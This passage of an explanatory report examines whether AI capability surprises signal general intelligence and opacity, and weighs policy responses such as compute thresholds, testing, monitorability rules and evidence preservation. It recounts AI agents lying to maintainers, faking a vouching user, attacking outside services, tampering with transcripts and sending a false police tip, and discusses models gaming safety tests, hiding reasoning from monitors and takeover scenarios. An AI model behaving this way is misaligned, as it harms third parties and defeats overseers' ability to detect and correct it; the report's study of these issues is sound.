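| Progress and opacity | Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Hinton | Closely |
| Progress only | Jensen Huang | Loosely, since announcing AGI doesn't commit Huang to a view on opacity |
| Opacity only | An OpenAI researcher | Only if general intelligence means learning efficiently |
| Neither | Krakauer and colleagues | Closely, if "neither" means that emergence is not enough to establish either |

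### Both at once

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton admitted that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026,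 *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both estimates assume the same pace, the yearly risk has to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years. That fits his expectation that AI itself will speed up progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

A takeover of this kind requires both readings to be true. The systems would have to be competent in enough fields to overpower governments, and their overseers would have to miss the danger or be unable to stop it.

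Christiano's main example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by AISI. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub and lied to a project's maintainers when they got in its way. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The episode is decent evidence of breadth, because the agent combined programming with social manipulation. It is weaker evidence of opacity, because overseers can understand a system that has bad goals, and in this case people could reconstruct afterwards what the agent had done and why.

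Hinton's argument connects the two readings more directly. He compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. If he is right, progress would make oversight harder even if researchers could explain every neuron. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but a simple program could check a formal proof of it. Hinton's comparison is more worrying for work that has no such checker, which includes most of what people would want a very capable system to do.

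Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also comes close to holding both readings. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI is "getting extremely capable" and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". But people can understand how a technology works without understanding its consequences, just as someone could have explained every part of an early car without foreseeing suburbs.

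### Progress without opacity

Few people, if any, argue that current models are both generally intelligent and well understood. Developers would have trouble defending that position because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, every leading laboratory has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached AGI, and OpenAI says its newest models are harder to monitor.

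In practice, holding this position is a matter of emphasis. Huang's post declaring AGI is one example. Another is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that America can't pause AI development because China won't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Bessent could accept everything researchers say about opacity and still think losing the race would be worse. His statement therefore shows how important he thinks progress is, but not whether he thinks anyone understands the systems.

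### Opacity without human-like generality

An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field makes the best case for this position in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026). The researcher thinks that language models are still far inferior to people in important ways. They need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and once trained they are frozen and learn only superficially. If intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into competence, they "lag very far behind us". Their benchmark scores may partly reflect how bad people are at simulating novel real-world situations.

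None of this reassures the researcher, who mainly worries that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects developers to create measures of good behaviour and scores to rise as they do on every other benchmark. Models will recognise the scenarios meant to tempt them and behave well. On this view, good behaviour in tests may stop being reliable evidence once models are more capable than today's.

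The statement also draws on the groups of agents that attacked outside systems during 2026. The researcher agrees that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks. But even someone who knew every mistake in the set-up would not have predicted that individual agents would sacrifice themselves for the group. Rewarding one behaviour in training had produced a different tendency that was only correlated with the reward.

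The researcher fits the "opacity only" position under one definition of generality. If generality is judged by breadth or economic usefulness, the researcher leans toward holding both readings, having predicted in the same statement that models' power to affect the world will keep growing quickly. The statement shows that the opacity reading doesn't depend on models learning as people do.

The journalist Josh Marshall, writing from outside the field, reaches a milder version of this view in Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*. Marshall distrusts talk of extinction and tries to ignore language about what programs "want" and look only at what they did. Marshall still finds that agents often do things their programmers can't predict, and compares setting them a task to drafting a contract, since people can keep to the letter of a contract while defeating its purpose.

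### Neither

Krakauer and colleagues reject both inferences from emergence, but they don't claim that today's models are transparent. Someone could agree with them and still think models are opaque for another reason, such as their size.

People who dismiss the danger of AI often seem to hold neither reading, but many of them are talking about extinction risk, which is a different question. According to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun finds discussions of existential risk ridiculous and in 2023 called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence". An amplifier is a tool, so his remark fits poorly with the progress reading, but it leaves open whether anyone can explain how the tool works. Linford (2026), in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks*, likewise reports that staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings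 vague, which is compatible with all four positions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, are closer to "neither" than most.

### How much a surprise should count

A surprising ability supports a reading only if it is more likely when that reading is true than when its rival is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the reading is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival is true)

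The natural alternative to the progress reading is that models learn many separate skills from text that covers them all. The alternative to the opacity reading is that people understand the systems well enough to know what they can do. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and each row starts with a 50% chance that the reading is true.

| Evidence | Reading | Probability if the reading is true | Probability if the rival is true | Chance afterwards |
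|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new skill close to ones the developer trained | Progress | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Success on tasks unlike any in training | Progress | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| A skill that forecasts made before training missed | Opacity | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| A skill that outsiders find months after release | Opacity | 60% | 10% | 86% |

In the top row, even odds become 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 55%. The shift is small because the ability was nearly as likely under the rival reading, even if it surprised everyone. This is partly true of Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, since Anthropic was deliberately improving the model's programming skills.

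With the same invented numbers, failure at the unfamiliar tasks would lower the chance that the progress reading is true from 50% to 39%. This drop is smaller than the rise after a success because, under the table's assumptions, even a general system fails those tasks 60% of the time.

The same calculation clarifies the OpenAI researcher's argument. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a safety test, while a dangerous one recognises the test and passes 99% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 50.3%, while a failure proves it is dangerous. This makes the researcher's view very hard to refute with behavioural tests, however many a model passes. Evidence from the model's internals could still count against that view, provided the model can't control that evidence too.

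The progress and opacity readings are compatible, because one event can support both. OpenAI reported that the general-purpose model that disproved Erdős's conjecture also behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The proof suggests that the model's skills transfer, which supports the progress reading, while the behaviour that the tests missed supports the opacity reading. But OpenAI had limited the model's use and was monitoring it, so staff noticed the behaviour, paused access and wrote new tests before restoring it. Their response weakens the case that the system was beyond oversight.

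People also learn less from surprises as they come to expect them. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) warned readers of *AI #197* that AI will gain capabilities in ways they had not considered. Someone who already believes this, whichever readings they hold, will learn little from another example.

### What would separate the readings

Results that the readings and their rivals predict differently would be more informative. The progress reading can be tested by checking whether gains in one field carry over to distant fields where developers did no extra training, or stay close to problems that developers can supply in bulk and check automatically. The evidence so far is mixed. AI systems have learned unfamiliar games quickly, which suggests that gains carry over, but they have also shown poor research judgment.

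To test the opacity reading, a developer could publish a list, before training its next model, of what the model will and won't be able to do, including skills the developer isn't aiming for. Outsiders could then spend six months after release looking for anything missing from the list. Researchers could test explanations in a similar way by examining a model's internals, predicting how it will behave in situations nobody has tried, and checking those predictions.

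If these forecasts and explanations became more accurate over several generations while capabilities kept growing, the opacity reading would lose much of its support and the progress reading would be unaffected. Continued growth matters here because surprises would also become rarer if progress slowed.

### A shared cause

The two readings probably appear together so often because the same training method encourages both. VandeHei and Allen quote Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software, but are "sort of growing it". Training gives the model skills that nobody specified, and developers have no plan showing how those skills work. Better prediction can increase both the skills and the opacity, since Wang and colleagues linked it to reasoning that models don't write down.

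Capable systems also change how much of the work their developers do themselves. OpenAI estimated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). The *Personal Statement on AI Risk* expresses concern that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of such work. METR faced a similar problem when investigating the Hugging Face attack, with so many records to examine that it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". A person could have read any one of those records, so this kind of opacity comes more from the amount of material than from how a network is built.

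Capable models can help with oversight, and developers may be able to train them to be easier to monitor, so greater capability does not necessarily make oversight harder.

### General and transparent, or narrow and opaque

Narrow systems can be opaque. OthelloGPT was trained on only one board game, and researchers who have its complete parameters still disagree about how it tracks the board. Nobody has yet built a system that is both general and transparent, so whether one could exist is partly a theoretical question that depends on what makes a system general.

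If generality means doing "more with less", as Krakauer and colleagues think, a more general system might well be easier to explain. One reusable concept would replace many separate tricks, much as a line of trigonometry replaced a list of memorised sums in the modular addition network. If generality is instead Kilov's archipelago of millions of narrow skills, the system may have no short description. Even if each skill were simple, people wouldn't have time to examine them all or foresee how they would combine.

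Even an ideal explanation would leave some things unpredictable. A chess player can't foresee every move of a stronger program, because a player who could would be able to play just as well as the program. But the player can know that the program will make only legal moves and will probably win. Overseers of a system more capable than themselves would likewise be unable to predict each step, so they would need reliable knowledge of its goals and of what it will never do.

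## What should policy do if new capabilities are steps toward general intelligence?

People who think AI is approaching general intelligence have reason to want policies in place before it arrives, but they disagree about which ones. Some want governments to stop developers from building it, while others want their own country or company to build it first.

### Stopping short of AGI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes one of the most detailed cases for stopping short of AGI. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and strong intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. A superhuman chess program doesn't qualify because it isn't general. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three properties, and he wants developers to build "Tool AI", powerful systems that lack at least one of them.

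Only part of his argument depends on opacity. He asks how anyone could control something they can neither understand nor predict, but he thinks many of the dangers would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A few companies could take over much of the economy, more people could make weapons of mass destruction, and a country might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Even someone who expects researchers to understand AI soon still has to address these dangers.

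Aguirre proposes that governments count and cap the computation developers use to train and run models. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and security features in the hardware. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt.

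A fixed cap would get weaker over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, developers could do with 10²⁶ FLOP what had taken 10²⁷ a little over three years earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies. Developers have also turned many general-purpose models into agents since Aguirre wrote, so governments would now have to restrict the development of products that people already use.

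A milder option is to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Companies might need the waiver because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A leading company could gain from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind, which is a good reason to want the evaluators as well as the waiver. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

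### Racing to build it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expected AGI soon but drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to build it before China did. He also thought a comfortable lead would make development safer, because the leader could use some of that time for safety work, while nobody in a close race could stop without risking losing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument against a pause also depends on what would happen if China pulled ahead.

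Companies have their own reasons to race. Aguirre points out that the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and that a company able to automate human labour could capture a large share of it. Others hope that AGI will cure diseases, in which case more people would die if it were delayed. Aguirre replies that people can get most of these benefits from AI tools, and that AGI would take power away from its builders.

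That last point is probably the crux. The invented numbers below give the harm a country expects, on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on what it and its rival do.

| What the country does | Harm if the rival slows | Harm if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 10 | 60 |
| Races, confident that it can control its AI | 5 | 40 |
| Races, doubtful that it can control its AI | 30 | 55 |

A confident country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is equally confident, both race and expect a harm of 40, although they could have reduced it to 10 if both had slowed down. A doubtful country does better by racing only if its rival races. Two doubtful countries would therefore both slow down if each could be sure that the other was doing so. Counting computation matters in Aguirre's plan because it could provide that assurance.

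Governments are a long way from such an agreement. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", and the US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. But without American cooperation, such a body would have trouble monitoring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

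### The EU's line at 10²⁵ operations

Any rule for advanced AI has to identify the models it covers. The EU's AI Act starts with general-purpose models, which show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, so generality here means breadth. Because nobody can list all those tasks, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can make images or video from text. There are exceptions. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify.

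The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Recital 111* page defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

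With the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate which side of the line it falls on. About two of the six operations go into the prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

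which is 63% of the way to the line. The first row of the next table is one of the Commission's own examples, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes.

| Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Status by computation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below both lines |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
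| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

The estimate covers only pre-training, while the Act also counts later steps that improve the model, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If those steps took more than 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 70-billion-parameter model would also exceed the Act's threshold.

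The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. Its great advantage is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that developers know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will cross the threshold. Computation is also a better guide to a model's general level than to any one skill, because it predicts loss well but is poor at predicting scores on single tasks. It is therefore more suitable for tracking progress toward general intelligence than for spotting a particular dangerous ability.

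Regulators who want to catch every model with a particular capability should lower the compute threshold as methods improve, while those who want to anticipate new capabilities should raise it as the largest models grow. Erben and colleagues prefer the second approach and recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would concentrate scrutiny on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also expect some capabilities to become less risky as society builds defences against them.

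Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, partly to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The legal text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

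Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so an old threshold that covers dozens of less advanced models could take attention away from the newest ones.

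By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including how much computation they used. As one such check, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared computation. The cause could be a false declaration or a real improvement in methods, and regulators would want to know about either.

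### Capability thresholds in company policies

Several developers have written safety frameworks whose rules depend on what a model can do. A framework names a dangerous ability, describes a test for it, and lists the safeguards the company must have once a model has that ability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to such harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

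Self-improvement is the category closest to general intelligence. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. These thresholds are hard to apply even with OpenAI's detailed records of its agents' work, because it is difficult to compare an engineer with agents that usually succeed at monitoring training runs but usually fail at writing model-serving code.

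In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological weapon. The company had not established that the model could do this. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when tests are uncertain, but it leaves the company to decide how much doubt is enough to require stricter safeguards.

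Companies also write these frameworks themselves and can change them. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause can let the least careful competitor influence everyone's standards, though a company that believes in racing will find it reasonable.

### What these triggers miss

Both kinds of trigger work best if a model's abilities are settled by the end of training, but often they aren't. Erben and colleagues say that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened, partly because models now do more computation while answering. GPT-6 Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that the software around a model also affects what it can do, and changing that software doesn't change the training computation.

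Other companies can also modify a finished model. PPC Land reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does so takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training computation. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modification that brings out a dangerous ability could use far less.

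Capability tests have a related weakness because they examine one particular set-up. According to Huxiu, OpenAI had to revise the safety documentation for GPT-Live in August 2026 because one of the safety tests had used a different back-end configuration from the released product. When OpenAI repeated the test with the right configuration, some results changed significantly. Huxiu's essay concludes that regulators should examine whole systems, including a model's memory, tools and permissions. That would be more accurate but would take much more work, since thousands of companies might build different systems around one model.

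Smaller models catching up is a separate problem, but it depends partly on whether "smaller" means fewer parameters or less computation. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but training it took more than twice as much computation. A computation threshold counts that extra training. It does not account for better algorithms, or for training on a stronger model's answers if the stronger model's computation is left out. For similar reasons, CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, warns that computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

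The Act partly protects against these gaps, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. According to Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), companies also may not be able to avoid the rules by keeping a model to themselves. But a provider whose model is above the line can try to show that the model's actual capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

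Both exceptions again depend on capability tests. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. Developers normally want high scores, but a developer contesting its legal status would want some low ones, and making a capable model fail a test is much easier than making a weak one pass.

### The contract that depended on AGI

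A law could in principle avoid proxies by applying to AGI itself. Microsoft and OpenAI tried something similar in their partnership, which began in 2019, by agreeing that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the companies' attempts to make the agreement workable.

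OpenAI's charter defined AGI in economic terms but didn't say how to measure whether a system met that definition. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accounting could help apply this test, but the test might classify a profitable narrow product as AGI and would exclude a general system that nobody had found a way to sell.

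In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a revised agreement under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The agreement also limited the computation Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI had declared AGI, so it relied partly on a computation limit as well as on the panel's judgment.

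The companies never announced a decision by the panel. In April 2026 they replaced these conditions with dates. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). None of the terms Microsoft listed depends on AGI any longer. The announcement doesn't explicitly say that the AGI clause is gone, but Willison and The Verge both infer that it is.

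About four months later, Greg Brockman and ARC Prize disagreed over whether GPT-6 Astra's results were enough to call it AGI. Under the October 2025 contract, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent that disagreement to the panel, with a great deal of money depending on the answer. The contract's history is a warning to legislators, because two companies with expert staff and complete freedom to choose a definition went through at least two tests for AGI before settling on dates instead. It doesn't prove that nobody can define AGI, since the companies may have changed the contract for ordinary commercial reasons.

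### The case against planning for AGI

Some critics think governments should not organise policy around AGI. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that forecasts of superintelligence depended on questionable assumptions. Gains from more data and computing power might stop or become too expensive, and impressive results on some tasks might not lead to general intelligence.

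O'Shaughnessy asked leaders to consider three questions. Is worry about superintelligence diverting attention from existing problems, such as privacy and discrimination? Is it justifying costly policies, such as AI training licences that small companies could not afford? And is it moving decisions into security forums that leave out civil-rights groups and poorer countries?

Several of the technical doubts look much weaker in late 2026. O'Shaughnessy wrote that models could not cope with unfamiliar events, but Astra has learned games it had never seen. The essay also credited supposed AI discoveries to the scientists who had put the problems into a suitable form. Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis partly fits that description, but the invariant subspace result fits it poorly because a model found the argument. But AI has not replaced most paid work, so doubts about the economic definition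 of AGI still have some support.

The three questions don't depend on the technical forecast. The EU's experience suggests that one law can address both kinds of problem, since all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. But the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for advanced models since August 2026, while the duty to assess how certain high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights starts in December 2027. That is the sort of gap O'Shaughnessy worried about, though it doesn't show that one displaced the other.

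In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new method and even longer to reorganise their work around it. A jump in what models can do therefore does not bring an equal jump in their effect on the world. They also distinguish capability from power, and think people can keep control by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do.

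Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and bank checks may stop more fraud than restrictions on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to limit advanced AI to a few companies, because such controls are hard to maintain as training gets cheaper. Concentration also means that one mistake or theft can affect everyone and that defenders have fewer tools.

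The strongest evidence for their view is the gap Naam found between AI's performance on benchmarks and at work, which gives employers a good reason to adopt agents slowly. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 are harder to reconcile with their view. OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face before most of the economy had adopted anything like it, so slow adoption gave no protection. But a researcher at OpenAI thought basic precautions could have prevented such attacks, and a policy of resilience would include precautions of that kind.

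Speed is the more serious difficulty. Mythos Preview arrived ahead of the trend, and defenders needed time to repair the flaws it could exploit. Resilience can work against fast progress only if people build defences before they know which ability is coming. This gives both people who doubt AGI and those who expect it soon a reason to support spending on those defences.

Resilience could also decline as AI gets better. Huxiu's essay recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which observed that operators of reliable machines get little practice and then have to take over when the hardest problems arise. A company whose AI works 80% of the time has to keep people who can do the job. If the AI works 99.99% of the time, paying those people may look wasteful. After a few years without them, the company may be unable to operate without the AI, whether or not anyone calls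 it AGI.

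## What should policy do if the systems are opaque and hard to oversee?

Company safety frameworks and the stricter parts of the EU's AI Act base duties on what a model can do. If nobody can list everything a model can do, governments also need rules that work without such a list. They need these rules even if general intelligence is a long way off, because narrow systems can also be opaque and dangerous. The research institute LawAI suggests that a German AI security institute should arguably cover specialised models as well as general-purpose ones. Its example is a genome-trained model that someone could use to design a new pathogen. LawAI also warns that too wide a remit could make such an institute lose focus.

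### What a passed test leaves open

*AI governance challenges part 1*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, argues against relying on tests. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, testers have strong evidence that it can lie, but if it never lies, they know only that it was honest in those hundred situations. CFG compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

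Suppose an ability shows up in one conversation out of 100,000. A thousand randomly chosen test conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a million users with one conversation each will run into it about ten times. Testers are better than random testing at finding the dangers they have in mind, because they choose prompts to bring those out, but they may be worse at finding anything else.

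Two teams of testers could estimate how many of a system's abilities remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 abilities, the other finds 15 and 10 of these are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different abilities, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every ability is equally easy to find, so it will probably undercount the well-hidden ones.

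CFG's examples of surprises after release are fairly harmless. ChatGPT once defined "distribute" when users asked it to repeat the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp". This shows that OpenAI hadn't seen all of its model's behaviour, but such a mistake is hardly a dangerous skill. The large gains in mathematics from prompting models to "think step by step" are a better example.

Tests are still useful to overseers, since a failed test gives them real information about the model. But CFG concludes that governments should not rely on tests alone to sort safe models from dangerous ones. It recommends combining them with other tools, such as liability and control over hardware.

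Tests before release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity test, using a model that OpenAI had not released. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) therefore calls for policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test models, as well as what they release.

### Who is to blame if nobody can read the reasoning?

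In *Suspicious Minds*, published by Lawfare in November, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it, and that capabilities must not advance in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. They begin with the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, in May, the software service RubyGems. Independent researchers discovered the RubyGems attack only later. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

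O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy". To prove a conspiracy, prosecutors generally have to use messages, documents and witnesses to show that people agreed on a plan. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are their chains of thought and the messages they send each other. If investigators couldn't read an agent's reasoning, they could still establish that it ran a command on somebody else's server, but they might not be able to tell whether it misread an instruction or attacked deliberately. They might then be unable to decide whether to blame the user who wrote the instruction or the company that trained the model.

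Winter and O'Keefe had already worked on the legal side of this in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which is about designing agents to obey human laws. One way to apply those laws is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken them. An earlier LawAI post calls this the "Fictive Approach" and predicts that it will become hard to apply, because agents can copy themselves, erase their memories and reason in forms nobody can read. A judge would have to decide whether such an act would be illegal for a human, even though no human could do it.

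One way to write into law the principle that people must be able to scrutinise AI is to require that systems stay monitorable. Korbak and colleagues proposed a mild version in 2025, recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of reasoning text. A stricter version could ban particular designs, such as those that let a model do most of its reasoning in its internal state (known in the field as neuralese).

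In a forum debate, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant thinks neuralese techniques are bad almost entirely because they make sabotage easier to hide, and notes that their defenders mostly argue that monitoring won't suffer. If monitoring is the main concern, a regulator could set a standard for results and leave the design to developers. For example, monitors might have to catch 95% of planted sabotage while flagging no more than 2% of innocent records. Developers would no doubt optimise for that test, and planted sabotage may not resemble the real thing.

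The other way is to require developers to keep evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used. Agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, and METR could not rule out better forgeries. METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning text, so the alterations were presumably elsewhere in the transcripts. The investigators could not question the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

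A duty to preserve the model after a serious incident would cost very little. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Today's best models may be many times larger, but storing one is still cheap compared with training it.

Some of the opacity in 2026 came simply from people not looking. Henry cites OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of reasoning text would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the monitor wasn't running.

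### Which tool for which kind of ignorance?

Governments can lack information that a developer has, or the developer may not have it either. Most of the tools under discussion are much better at fixing the first problem.

| Tool | What people learn from it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures that the developer has noticed | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Outside auditors | Whether the developer follows its rules, and how models do on the auditors' tests | Abilities that auditors don't think to test |
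| Government evaluators inside companies | How unreleased models behave and how staff use them | Whatever the available methods can't detect |
| Approval before release | What the developer can show about the model | Abilities that users will discover later |
| Liability | Little directly, but developers have a reason to investigate | Harm that nobody traces to the model |

Incident reports take little effort, and they let one company learn from another's failure. But Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that even the most striking AI security incident so far may not have triggered a duty to report, and that accountability has depended on a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership and a self-audit. The number of incidents could also be a problem. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases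 in which experiments went wrong, far more than a small agency could read closely.

Companies also have a reason not to record why their AI systems cause harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarises a paper on how an engineer who works out the cause also produces evidence for anyone who sues. Companies therefore produce less of the analysis they need to make their systems safer, and their boards see less of it.

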